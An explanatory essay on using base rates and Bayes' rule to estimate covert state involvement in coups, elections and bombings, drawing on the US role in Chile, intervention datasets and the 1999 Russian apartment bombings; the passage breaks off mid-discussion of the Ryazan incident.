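# Base Rates as Priors for Claims of Covert State Involvement

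## What a prior is, and what counts as state involvement

Governments sometimes sponsor coups, bombings, sabotage and killings abroad and then deny any involvement. Their opponents also blame them for events they had no part in. Anyone judging such an accusation rarely has a confession or a written order, at least in the first years. One way to judge it is to find out how often a state proved to be behind similar past events, then adjust that figure for the evidence in the present case. Statisticians call the starting figure a prior. The method comes from probability theory, and CIA analysts experimented with it during the Cold War.

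One long-running dispute of this kind concerns Chile. On 11 September 1973 its armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president, and a junta led by General Augusto Pinochet took power. Many people believe the United States was behind the coup. The CIA denies it, and CBS News quoted a spokeswoman as saying that the agency knew of the plotting but "did not instigate it". Arguments about the claim tend to begin, and often end, with either "they always do this" or "there is no proof".

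People who say "they always do this" about Chile are thinking of earlier cases, perhaps Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and concluding that this one is probably the same. They have a high prior, but they haven't asked whether the evidence from Chile should raise or lower it. Chileans had reasoned this way before 1973, with some success. The Church Committee, a US Senate committee under Frank Church, investigated the CIA in 1975, and its staff report on Chile appears in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Activities*. The CIA had spent some three million dollars on Chile's 1964 presidential election. The amount of unexplained money and the number of leaflets and broadcasts exposed the operation, and Latin Americans then presumed that the United States would interfere in the 1970 election too. They were right, although the CIA did much less that time.

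People who reject a claim because "there is no proof" are also using a prior, and a very low one. If a claim's probability starts near zero, only something close to proof can make it probable. In 1973 Charles Meyer, a senior State Department official, testified that the United States had "financed no candidates, no political parties" in Chile. Outsiders had no proof to the contrary at the time, but in December 1975 the Church Committee detailed the payments. Some people who say "there is no proof" mean a rule about when to accuse, not a belief about what happened. An editor may refuse to print a charge that she thinks is 60% likely, but she should then give that figure and not imply that the lack of proof reduced it to zero.

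### Priors, odds and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to the case, and the posterior is the probability afterward. The prior often rests on a base rate, which is the share of past cases of a given kind in which such a claim was true. Those past cases make up the reference class. Choosing them is difficult, and so is counting operations that never came to light.

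The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule connects the three quantities, and Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* states it in this form:

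posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of accusations of a certain kind are true, and that a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear if an accusation is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 49, a probability of 10/59, or about 17%. Counting cases gives the same odds. Out of 1,000 accusations, 20 are true and 980 are false. If the evidence appears in half of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, it appears in 10 true cases and 49 false ones.

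If evidence is ten times as likely when an accusation is true as when it is false, it raises a prior of about 2% to only 17%, so the accusation is still probably false. The same evidence would raise a prior of 30% to 81%. Two people can therefore interpret an intercepted message in the same way and still disagree about the accusation, and arguing about the message won't resolve their disagreement because it comes from their priors.

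In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's tests of Bayes' rule, used troop movements to explain the likelihood ratio. If a deployment to the border is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, seeing one doubles the odds of war. To find the ratio, the analyst estimates how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it looks. The analyst also needs a prior, and Zlotnick wrote that there is "no escaping some starting estimate".

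Leaving out that starting estimate is a common mistake, known as base-rate neglect. Arbital illustrates the arithmetic with a medical test for a disease that one patient in five has. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones four to one, so out of 100 patients, 24 healthy people and 18 sick ones test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 43% chance of being sick, though someone who ignored the base rate might guess about 90%. With covert operations, people are often tempted to make the same mistake when an attack "fits" some government's methods. Whether that fit means much depends on how many attacks by others would also fit, and on how often that government is responsible to begin with.

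How far a base rate should determine someone's prior is debatable. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised an article by Koehler for paying too little attention to the difference between a base rate that requires a matching probability and one that merely permits it. Someone who knows only that 2% of coups had a foreign sponsor can reasonably start at 2%, but learning that a particular government had tried to keep the president targeted in the coup out of office three years earlier would give them good reason to start somewhere else.

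### What makes an operation covert

Congress first wrote a definition of covert action into law in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). It did so after the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as US government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes intelligence gathering, counterintelligence and administrative work; traditional diplomacy and military activity; traditional law enforcement; and routine support for the open work of other agencies.

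A covert operation is a state action designed so that the state's role stays hidden or deniable. The statute refers to one government, but the idea applies to any. The test is what the government intended, so an operation is still covert if newspapers expose it. President Ford publicly acknowledged the US role in Chile in September 1974, but the earlier payments were still covert. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) distinguishes covert operations, which conceal the sponsor, from clandestine ones, which conceal the activity itself. A wiretap, for example, fails once the target notices it, while a pipeline bombing is meant to be noticed and only its sponsor has to stay hidden.

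The exclusion for intelligence gathering is hard to apply in practice. The Church Committee pointed out that CIA money for a political party counted as covert action, while CIA money for an informer inside the same party counted as intelligence collection, though the effects could be hard to tell apart. The agency's contacts with Chilean officers between 1970 and 1973 were officially for collection, but they also kept Washington in touch with the group most likely to replace Allende. An official can therefore truthfully deny any covert action in support of a coup while leaving out contacts that most people would call involvement.

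### Five levels of involvement

"Involvement" covers at least five things. A state may have known about an act in advance, encouraged the people who did it, given them material help such as money or weapons, directed them, or carried out the act with its own personnel.

Knowing about a coup in advance and running one are different levels of involvement, and each needs its own prior. Intelligence services routinely watch foreign armies, so it should not be surprising if some foreign government hears of a coup before it happens. A coup that foreign officers run from start to finish ought to be much rarer. Any estimate of how often states are "behind" coups must therefore specify which level of involvement counts.

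The probabilities assigned to different levels of involvement must also be consistent. A claim cannot be more probable than another claim it entails, because the second is true whenever the first is. A state that directed a plot also knew about it, so giving direction 40% and foreknowledge 30% is a mistake whatever the evidence.

The five levels do not nest perfectly. A government can fund a newspaper without knowing that a coup is coming, and a government that sends its own commandos may have nobody to encourage. We can fix this by putting "at least" in front of each level and asking whether the state went at least that far. The probabilities can then only fall or stay the same as the level rises. Someone might hold, again with invented numbers, that a state at least knew of a plot (80%), at least encouraged it (45%), at least gave it material help (20%), at least directed it (6%), and carried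 it out itself (1%). Subtracting the next level's probability from a level's own gives the chance that the state went that far and no further. On these figures, there is a 35% chance that the state knew and did nothing more, and a 20% chance that it did not know.

Evidence also bears on particular levels of involvement. If a document shows that an embassy had the date of a coup two days ahead, foreknowledge is nearly certain. But the embassy might well have had the date whether it was directing the plotters or only watching them, so the document does little to separate the two. People writing about covert operations often prove foreknowledge and then write as if that established direction.

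### Chile, 1970 to 1973

The American record in Chile concerns two separate attempts to take power, and the levels differ between them.

Allende came first in the presidential election of 4 September 1970 but did not win a majority, so the Chilean Congress had to choose between him and the runner-up on 24 October. On 15 September President Nixon told the CIA's director, Richard Helms, that an Allende government was unacceptable, and ordered the agency to play a direct role in organising a military coup without the knowledge of the State Department, the Defense Department or the US ambassador. Officials called this effort Track II. The Church Committee found that the CIA made 21 contacts with key military and police officers between 5 and 20 October, and promised strong support from Washington to those who leaned towards a coup.

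According to the agency's report to Congress thirty years later (CIA, 2000), it worked with three groups of plotters. All of them thought, as the CIA did, that they had to kidnap the army's commander, General René Schneider, because he insisted on respecting the constitution. The CIA gave one group three submachine guns, ammunition and tear gas, which came back unused. Another group, under the retired general Roberto Viaux, shot Schneider dead in a failed abduction on 22 October. The CIA had earlier encouraged Viaux's group to launch a coup, but withdrew its support four days before the attack because it judged that they could not succeed. It found no sign that anyone had planned to kill Schneider. The level therefore depends on the act, even within Track II. The CIA admits giving material help for a coup, but the weapons did not go to the group that killed Schneider.

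Once Chile's Congress had confirmed Allende, US policy shifted to weakening him. After he took office, a sub-cabinet panel called the 40 Committee approved more than $7 million in covert support for his opponents. About $1.5 million went to *El Mercurio*, the country's largest newspaper. According to CIA documents that the Church Committee read, the propaganda effort played a significant part in setting the stage for the 1973 coup. US bilateral aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. Much of this economic pressure was open policy, so it is evidence of hostility but not of covert action. The panel never approved money for the truck owners and other strikers who were bringing the economy to a halt, but a private group funded by the CIA passed them $2,800. The agency rebuked the group but funded it again the following month.

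The CIA's foreknowledge of the 1973 coup in Chile is now largely undisputed. The agency had penetrated the main group of plotters by January 1972, and it received reports on the planning throughout July, August and September 1973. On 10 September, the day before the coup, a Chilean officer told a CIA officer about the plan and asked for American help. According to the CIA, its officer replied that the United States would not help because this was an internal Chilean matter, but that he would forward the request to Washington.

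But the CIA's knowledge of the plot was patchy. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified records, posted two of Nixon's daily intelligence briefs from that week. The brief of 8 September reported no evidence of a coordinated plan among the three services, and the brief of 11 September, the morning of the coup, reported that the plotters might still lack one. That assessment is less surprising if the CIA was watching from outside than if Nixon was directing the plot, although a secret channel like Track II might not have appeared in a written brief.

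Whether the United States encouraged the 1973 coup in Chile is harder to settle. In November 1971 the CIA's Santiago station suggested that its work inside the Chilean military should aim at a coup, but headquarters refused, saying it had no authority to do that. The next month the agency passed a Chilean officer a packet of material, including a forged letter, in a scheme to turn the army against Allende's links with Cuba. The Church Committee concluded that the United States had probably given the plotters the impression that it would not mind a coup, and that US officials may at times have stimulated the plotting they were supposed to monitor. The CIA concedes that it "probably appeared to condone" the takeover.

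| The United States... | Coup attempt, October 1970 | Coup, September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| knew | Yes | Yes |
| encouraged it | Yes, on Nixon's order | Tacitly, by the CIA's own account; disputed beyond that |
| gave material help | Yes, weapons for one group | Neither official inquiry found any to the plotters; money did reach Allende's civilian opponents |
| directed it | In part: the CIA pressed for a coup and advised on timing, but the plotters had their own plans | Neither official inquiry found evidence |
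| carried it out | No, Chileans did | No, the Chilean armed forces did |

The findings in the right-hand column are limited by how much the investigators could see. *The Harvard Crimson* complained within weeks, in *Coverup in The Senate* (1975), that the committee's conclusions rested on half-truths and omissions. Later releases gave the critics some support. The National Security Archive (2025) lists records that never reached the committee, including Helms's notes of a National Security Council meeting in November 1970, transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls, and the papers on $35,000 that the CIA paid to Schneider's killers after his death. The Archive reports that in one of those calls, soon after the coup, Kissinger told Nixon that the United States had "helped" and had "created the conditions as best as possible". The remark is good evidence of what the White House wanted.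 But creating conditions describes the now undisputed three-year campaign against Allende at least as well as it describes any dealings with the officers who staged the coup on 11 September.

Bayes' rule shows that the disagreement over whether Washington directed the 1973 coup is about how thorough the official inquiries were. Suppose two observers both start at 30% because of Track II, and two inquiries then find no evidence of direction. The inquiries would find none if Washington did not direct the coup, so how far each observer lowers the estimate depends on how likely the inquiries were to miss the evidence if it did. An observer impressed that the committee uncovered Track II, which even the ambassador had not known about, might put the chance of a miss at one in five and end at about 8%. Another, thinking of the withheld White House papers, might put it at four in five and end at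 about 26%. They can reach these different estimates without disputing any of the documents.

The National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* describes a "fierce debate" still going on in 2023 about how much the United States contributed to the coup. Some of the debate is about what "involved" means rather than about the facts. Someone who uses the word for anything from encouragement upwards can say that the United States was involved, citing Track II, the millions of dollars for the opposition, the cut in aid and the reports from inside the plot. Someone who reserves it for material help or more can accept all of that evidence and still say that the United States was not involved, because no inquiry has found American money, weapons or orders going to the men who carried out the coup.

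People who agree on the level of US involvement in the Chilean coup might still disagree about whether it would have happened without the Americans. The CIA reports a consensus in the US government by October 1972 that the Chilean military meant to act and did not need American support. The Church Committee declined to weigh foreign against domestic causes of Allende's fall and called the academic debate on the subject endless. Levels of involvement can't be used to settle the question, because they measure how far a state took part, not how much difference it made. A government can direct a plot that would have succeeded anyway, or push a country towards a coup by refusing loans, without ever meeting a plotter.

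## Counting past covert operations, including those never exposed

To calculate a base rate for covert involvement, researchers need to know how many events of a certain kind took place and in how many of them a state secretly took part. Coups and elections make the news, so researchers can list most of them. Secret involvement may come out decades later or never. Counting only the confirmed cases therefore gives too low a rate, while counting every accusation probably gives one that is too high.

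### Levin's list of election interventions

Political scientists have done this counting most thoroughly for elections. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) introduced PEIG, a dataset of the times between 1946 and 2000 when the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to decide another country's national election. Levin included an act only if the foreign government intended it to help or hurt one side and it involved significant expense or risk, such as campaign money or damage to relations if the plan came out. The dataset therefore includes secretly paying a party or publicly threatening to cut off aid if a candidate the foreign government opposes wins, but not praising a candidate or paying for a fair vote.

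Thailand's 1969 election is on the list because the US government secretly gave millions of dollars to one party, the UTPT. Levin had the records of the American committee that approved the money, which showed that the committee meant to improve the party's chances.

Levin began his search with two lists of alleged American interventions, one by a critic of US foreign policy and the other by a former CIA officer. He thought both compilers had clear biases and sometimes used dubious sources, so he checked their entries against congressional investigations, declassified histories, diplomatic documents and memoirs. For Soviet operations he relied mainly on Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who spent twelve years summarising secret files and smuggled the summaries to the West after the Cold War.

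False accusations were fairly common in these years, and some were deliberate. During West Germany's 1953 election, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accused members of the rival Social Democrats of secretly taking East German money, though he knew the charge was false. To exclude such charges, Levin counted a covert case only if he had an official admission, government documents or reliable research based on them, testimony from a reliable official who had taken part in or witnessed the operation, or a report by a journalist with excellent government sources.

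Levin found 117 interventions, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. Voters in the target country did not know about 64.1% of them before election day. Independent countries held 937 competitive national elections for the executive during the same period. Dividing 117 by 937 gives 12.5%, or one in eight, but Levin writes that the two powers intervened in about one in nine elections.

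The two figures differ because one counts interventions and the other counts elections. The two powers backed opposing sides in seven elections, so those elections account for fourteen interventions. Another four interventions took place in elections that Levin did not class as competitive, so they are not among the 937. Subtracting the seven duplicates and those four from the 117 interventions leaves 106 elections, which is 11.3% of 937, or about one in nine.

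For claims of secret involvement, we also have to exclude the overt cases. Levin's percentage implies 75 covert interventions, equal to about 8% of the elections. That figure combines both powers, but an accusation usually names only one. By Levin's figures, the United States intervened covertly about 53 times and the Soviet Union or Russia about 22 times, or in roughly 5.7% and 2.3% of the elections.

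None of these figures is the share of accusations that are true. A newspaper report that Washington secretly funded a candidate is additional evidence, since accusations are presumably more common where interference occurred. Readers can still start from 5.7%, but they then need to update it using the accusation's likelihood ratio. Levin screened out the false accusations but did not publish how many there were. With that number, we could calculate directly how often accusations of this kind prove true.

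PEIG also doesn't cover interventions by other governments. Levin left out Britain, France and China because he could not get comparable records of their covert activities. He thinks Iran probably intervened in Iraq's 2010 election, and he cites interventions by Venezuela's Hugo Chávez in Peru and Nicaragua. An election he lists as free of American and Soviet interference might have had interference from another country.

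### Sampling elections at random

Johannes Bubeck and Nikolay Marinov (2019) counted election interventions differently in *Actors, Policies, Strategies*. They began with a random or representative sample of about 10% of all elections since the Second World War and listed the foreign powers and organisations that might have a stake in each election. They then researched how the government and the opposition viewed those outsiders, and what, if anything, the outsiders did to support a candidate or the electoral process.

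In *How Election Interventions Work* (2019), Bubeck and Marinov report that more than half of all elections featured outside intervention, a much higher figure than Levin's one in nine. Both figures could be correct, because Bubeck and Marinov consider many possible interveners where Levin considers two, and they include support for the electoral process, some of which Levin excludes as neutral. Their figure would be a poor prior for the claim that the CIA secretly paid a particular candidate, since it also covers other governments, open acts and help that favoured nobody.

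Sampling lets researchers search every election in the sample equally hard. Levin worked from a list of suspected cases and gave special attention to countries where either power had intervened by other means, such as Guatemala, Iran and South Korea. That was a sensible way to find interventions, but it made him more likely to miss one in a country that nobody suspected. But sampling produces few cases. A 10% sample of Levin's elections would contain only seven or eight of his 75 covert interventions, too few for us to learn much about any one government.

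### Coups and the missing denominator

Levin's dataset leaves out coups. In an interview carried by WLRN (2016), a Florida radio station, he said he had not counted the American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and that the total would be larger if he had.

Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War. The book covers attempts made by killing a leader, sponsoring a coup, meddling in an election or secretly helping dissidents. O'Rourke searched the US National Archives, the National Security Archive and several presidential libraries, and got some of the documents declassified through freedom-of-information requests, according to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of the book. The roundtable gives the period as 1947 to 1989 and reports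 that 39% of the covert attempts replaced the leader.

The United States secretly tried to overthrow a foreign government 64 times, or about three times every two years. That count is not a base rate. To find the share of coups the United States backed, we would need the total number of coups, including those in which no foreign government was involved. Thirty American-backed coups would be 30% of 100 coups but 5% of 600.

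The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois is the largest list of coups. It has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed coups and 281 conspiracies. Dividing O'Rourke's 64 American attempts by 1,161 gives 5.5%, but that isn't the share of coups the United States was behind, because the two lists don't match. O'Rourke's list includes election meddling and aid to rebels, and it stops in 1989. One American operation could also last for years and involve several plots, or end before anybody attempted a coup.

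We can at least set a rough ceiling on the share of successful coups that the American operations O'Rourke found could account for. If 39% of those 64 attempts replaced the leader, that makes about 25, though some of those leaders may not have fallen in a coup. If only half of the Cline Center's 472 successful coups took place before 1990, the American operations could account for at most about 11% of them. The figure would be higher if O'Rourke missed any operations, or if we also counted coups that the United States merely knew about in advance.

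The Cline Center's coders recorded whether any foreign government was involved in each coup, but not which one. Anyone with the data can therefore calculate the share of coups with known foreign involvement. Spanish-language media reported that the project had documented more than 300 cases of US involvement in coup attempts, but the Center has explained that it never conducted such a study or made such a claim.

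To get a base rate for American involvement, someone would have to match each coup with O'Rourke's operations and decide how much involvement counts. Scholars disagree about where to set that threshold, as Nedal and Schramm note in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (2025), a study of how Congress restrains covert action.

The definition of a coup also affects the result. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps a separate list, doesn't count the fall of a government as a coup if invading foreign forces overthrew it or gave crucial support. That definition is reasonable, but anyone who uses the list as a denominator leaves out the cases in which a foreign state did the most, and will underestimate how often foreign states overthrow governments themselves.

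### Estimating a rate from a few cases

If few past events closely resemble a new case, dividing the number that involved a state by the total can give an unreasonable prior. Suppose investigators have solved five bombings of radio transmitters and found no foreign state behind any of them. This method would give a prior of zero for a sixth bombing, and no evidence could then raise the probability that a foreign state was responsible.

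A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the claim was true in k cases out of n, the estimate for the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

For the five bombings this gives 1/7, or about 14%. If a state had been behind two of the five, the rule would give 3/7, or 43%, compared with 40% by simple division. The rule in effect adds two imaginary cases, one in which a state was responsible and one in which it was not. It follows from Bayes' rule if we assume, before seeing any cases, that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. The two extra cases hardly matter when the numbers are large. Levin's 106 elections out of 937 come to 11.3% by division and 11.4% by Laplace's rule.

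With few cases, that starting assumption strongly affects the estimate, and it is often a bad one. It implies a rate of 50% before any cases are examined, although few people think that foreign states carry out half of all bombings. Someone who believes from other evidence that the rate is around 8% can instead add twelve imaginary cases, one of them carried out by a state. Five real bombings with no state involvement then give an estimate of 1/17, or about 6%. The more confident the person is in the 8%, the more imaginary cases they should use.

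Whichever version we use, n should include only solved cases. If investigators had solved only three of the five bombings, n would be 3. Counting the other two as bombings with no state involvement would assume part of what we are trying to estimate, because a bombing that a state concealed well is more likely than most to stay unsolved.

### Correcting for hidden cases and false accusations

Levin's 8% is a recorded rate, and it could differ from the true rate for two reasons. He may have missed real interventions, and he may have listed some that never happened. We can correct for both if we are willing to estimate how common each error is. The detection rate is the share of real covert operations that are on the record. The false-positive rate is the share of untouched elections that are on the record by mistake. The recorded rate combines them:

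recorded rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Assume that the detection rate for covert election interventions is 60% and the false-positive rate is 1%. If the recorded rate is 8%, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 12%.

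If the true rate is about 12%, 111 of the 937 elections had a covert intervention. Researchers found 67 of those and missed 44. With a false-positive rate of 1%, they also listed 8 of the other 826 elections by mistake, which brings the total to the 75 on record. About one recorded case in nine is therefore wrong.

This is how the estimate changes with other assumptions, keeping the recorded rate at 8%:

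| Detection rate | No false positives | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 24% | 19% |
| 60% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 8% | 6% |

Levin's strict rules of evidence make the left-hand column the most plausible for his data. He told The Real News that he believed he had found "the vast majority" of interventions, although the CIA or the KGB might still be hiding a few. If he is right, the true rate of covert intervention is about 9%, but if he found fewer than a third of them, it is about 27%. Readers cannot tell from his list alone which figure is closer.

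A researcher who insists on documents will list few false cases but will miss operations whose papers are still secret. Accepting press reports adds more real operations, but also more false rumours. These false cases distort the count most when state involvement is rare. If a record lists state involvement in 1% of events, and its compilers wrongly find involvement in 1% of the events that had none, every case on it could be a mistake.

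The formula also wrongly assumes that researchers are equally likely to detect every operation. Counts of known operations partly reflect how well each government keeps secrets. Levin's evidence on the United States comes from congressional inquiries and a fairly open system of declassification, while most of his evidence on covert Soviet operations comes from one defector's notes. He recorded 53 covert interventions by the United States and 22 by the Soviet Union, more than twice as many. If he found 80% of the American cases and 50% of the Soviet ones, and made no false attributions, the true numbers would be about 66 and 44, and the United States would have intervened one and a half times as often.

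### Why recent decades look cleaner than they were

Governments keep papers on covert operations secret for decades, and officials often wait until they retire to write about the operations. Suppose a state secretly interfered in 10% of elections in both the 1950s and the 2010s, and researchers have so far found 60% of the earlier cases and 20% of the later ones. The known cases would make up 6% of elections in the 1950s and 2% in the 2010s, so the state would appear to have cut its interference by two-thirds.

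Levin stopped his original list at the end of 2000 so that evidence on recent operations would have time to emerge. Anyone estimating a prior for a current accusation must therefore choose between older data that are fairly complete and newer data that are not. Using the older data assumes that states still behave as they did, while the newer data need a correction for operations that researchers have not yet found.

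Overt acts don't have this delay, because a public threat is on the record the day someone makes it. In *Inside Jobs*, a late 2025 interview from the Ralph Bunche Institute, Levin says that explicit threats or promises feature in more than 30% of election interventions since the Cold War. Governments may have come to prefer them, or secret payments may have been just as common in those years, with most of the records still classified.

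Some of the apparent lulls in covert activity are real, though. Nedal and Schramm compared the covert cases in Levin's and O'Rourke's lists over time. Both series peak in the 1950s and 1960s, reach their lowest point in the mid-to-late 1970s and rise again under President Reagan. Slow declassification cannot explain that pattern by itself, because papers from the 1980s should be harder to get than older ones from the 1970s. Estimates of CIA spending on covert action, which don't depend on anyone having discovered particular operations, also fall sharply from 1968–69 and rise after 1979.

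### Estimating how many cases are missing

Correcting the count for operations never exposed requires a detection rate, which we can't observe directly because nobody has a complete list of secret operations. We can estimate it from the overlap between two incomplete lists if their sources are independent. Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

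Suppose that one archive contains evidence of 40 covert operations and another contains evidence of 30, and that 20 of them appear in both. The second archive has half of the operations in the first. If it also has half of all operations, then its 30 are half of the total, and the total is 60. The general formula is

estimated total = (number in archive A × number in archive B) / number in both

The two archives together contain 50 different operations out of an estimated 60, so about 10 are missing from both, and the detection rate is about 83%.

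The estimate depends on the archives being independent. An operation that went badly wrong is likely to leave traces in every archive, while a small, successful one may leave none. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the formula underestimates the total. Levin's Soviet sources show how hard this is to avoid. Besides Mitrokhin's notes on KGB files, he used a study of payments to foreign parties that drew on the Soviet Communist Party's archives. It helps that the KGB and the Party were different institutions, but if KGB officers delivered some of the Party's money, those payments are more likely than others to appear in both sources.

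Coup researchers have compared their lists and found many gaps. An earlier Cline Center release had 943 coup events for 1945 to 2019, and the current version has 1,161. Part of the increase comes from new coups, but a good deal comes from other scholars' lists. The Center added 66 events in 2025 after reviewing cases that the political scientists Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded, and another 47 in 2026 from a dataset called Colpus. Not all of these were oversights, since some reflect different definitions of a coup. But coups are usually public, and the Center was still adding dozens of old ones after more than ten years of work, so researchers have probably missed a larger share of secret payments.

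Researchers can also test a list by searching again. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the dataset to 2014 and adds cases from the original period that Levin had missed or been unable to confirm. The new version covers 25.5% more years and contains 37.4% more interventions. In the interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, Levin confirmed that the updated figure is one election in eight, up from one in nine.

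The 37.4% increase is about 44 interventions, but we can't tell from the two percentages how many of those date from before 2001. If the two powers kept up their old pace of just over two interventions a year, they made roughly 30 in the fourteen added years, which leaves about 14 that Levin missed the first time. His original search would then have found 117 of the 131 pre-2001 cases he now knows about, or roughly 89%.

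But the pace may well have changed. The HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) quotes Levin as saying that the problem is "somewhat more common now" because more countries hold fairly competitive elections. If the powers intervened about three times a year after 2000, those years would account for nearly all of the growth, and he would have missed almost nothing before 2001. If they intervened less often after 2000 than before, he missed more than 14 of the earlier interventions.

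A detection rate of 89% would be too optimistic, because a second search by the same scholar, in many of the same kinds of source, will mostly find cases he could have found the first time. It will miss operations whose records are still secret and those that nobody wrote down.

### Whether leaks limit the number of hidden cases

Many people doubt that many operations remain undiscovered, because they believe somebody always talks. In 2016 David Grimes, a physicist at Oxford, published a mathematical model of this idea. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reproduced the abstract and main results in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*. The model uses the number of people who know the secret, the time that has passed, and the chance that any one person reveals it, deliberately or by accident.

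Grimes used known scandals to estimate the chance that a conspiracy would be exposed. They included PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He then applied his estimate to popular conspiracy theories and calculated that, if they were true, a faked Moon landing would have come out in 3.7 years and a suppressed cure for cancer in 3.2. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable.

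Most covert operations need far fewer people than a faked Moon landing. In a simple version of the model, N people each have a small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, and they act independently. The probability that it is still secret after t years is then about

e^(−pNt)

If p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, is five in a million, fifty people have about a 99% chance of keeping it for fifty years. If p is one in a thousand, that chance falls to about 8%. For an operation of this size, the chance of keeping the secret therefore depends almost entirely on p.

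Critics attacked how Grimes estimated p. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that only exposed conspiracies can supply the data, and compared this to deciding that most criminals are stupid because the prisons are full of stupid ones. If exposed conspiracies were more prone to leaks than the rest, Grimes's p is too high and conspiracies stay secret longer than his model predicts. Schneier later added a link to an essay that he said "debunks" the research.

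Other readers objected to how the model treats people and leaks. The Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people, but according to a 1945 article in *Life* magazine, probably no more than a few dozen knew its full meaning. The number of employees is therefore a poor guide to the number who could give a secret away. Another reader mentioned Jimmy Savile, the British television presenter. His victims reported his crimes for decades, but nobody with the power to expose him acted, and the public didn't learn of them. An insider's story about a covert operation can likewise circulate for years without meeting the standard of evidence for a dataset like Levin's.

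O'Rourke's research is a better guide to covert operations than Grimes's model. She found that most attempts at covert regime change fail to stay covert. Because she worked in the archives, she could include operations that stayed secret at the time, which a study of scandals would miss. Her data still omit operations that neither leaked nor left a document she could obtain, so the true share that stay secret must be at least somewhat higher than in her data.

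Leaks probably limit how many attempts to overthrow governments stay hidden, since arming rebels or organising a coup usually involves many people, some of whom end up in prison or exile with reason to talk. Leaks limit the number of hidden payments to politicians much less, because a payment may involve only a handful of people, and both sides have good reason to keep quiet. A detection rate of 60% might therefore be too low for armed uprisings and too high for bribes, so anyone correcting a base rate should use a detection rate specific to that kind of operation.

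## Choosing which past cases to compare with

Elections, coups and bombings have different base rates of covert state involvement, and a single event can belong to many such classes. Nothing about the event determines which class is the right one to compare it with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

In September 1999 bombs destroyed four apartment buildings in Russia and killed about 300 people. The authorities blamed Islamist militants from the North Caucasus, while some critics blame the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. An analyst could compare these attacks with other bombings during insurgencies, nearly all of which insurgents carry out, or with other attacks that helped a new leader gain power, a larger share of which governments may well have staged. Two analysts who choose different comparison groups will start with very different priors for state involvement.

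### The apartment bombings and who is blamed for them

According to Meduza, an independent Russian news site, fighters led by the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev and the Saudi jihadist Ibn al-Khattab invaded the Russian republic of Dagestan on 7 August 1999. Two days later President Boris Yeltsin made Vladimir Putin, the director of the FSB, his prime minister and chosen successor. Bombs then blew up an apartment building in Buynaksk, Dagestan, on 4 September, two in Moscow on the 9th and 13th, and one in the southern city of Volgodonsk on the 16th. Russia went back to war in Chechnya, Putin became very popular, and he won the presidency the following March.

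The official investigation concluded that Khattab and another Saudi, Abu Omar al-Saif, had organised the attacks. Eleven people received sentences ranging from three years to life. The men convicted of carrying out the bombings came from the North Caucasus republics of Dagestan and Karachay-Cherkessia, and none was Chechen. Achemez Gochiyaev, whom the FSB calls the direct organiser, is still at large. The militants were already fighting Russian troops, so they had a motive. A Moscow estate agent also recognised a client from a police sketch of one of the bombers and called the FSB. Its officers found more explosives, with timers set for 21 September, in a storage space the client had rented.

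The American journalist David Satter argues in an article for the Hudson Institute that the FSB carried out the bombings to create a pretext for the war and make Putin president. His main evidence comes from Ryazan. On the evening of 22 September, a resident there saw two men and a woman carrying sacks into the basement of his building. Police found three sacks, and a preliminary test indicated explosives. Satter says the test showed hexogen, the explosive used in the four successful bombings. Meduza reports that the next day a telephone operator overheard someone in Moscow advising a caller to leave Ryazan "one by one", and that the Moscow number belonged to the FSB's head office.

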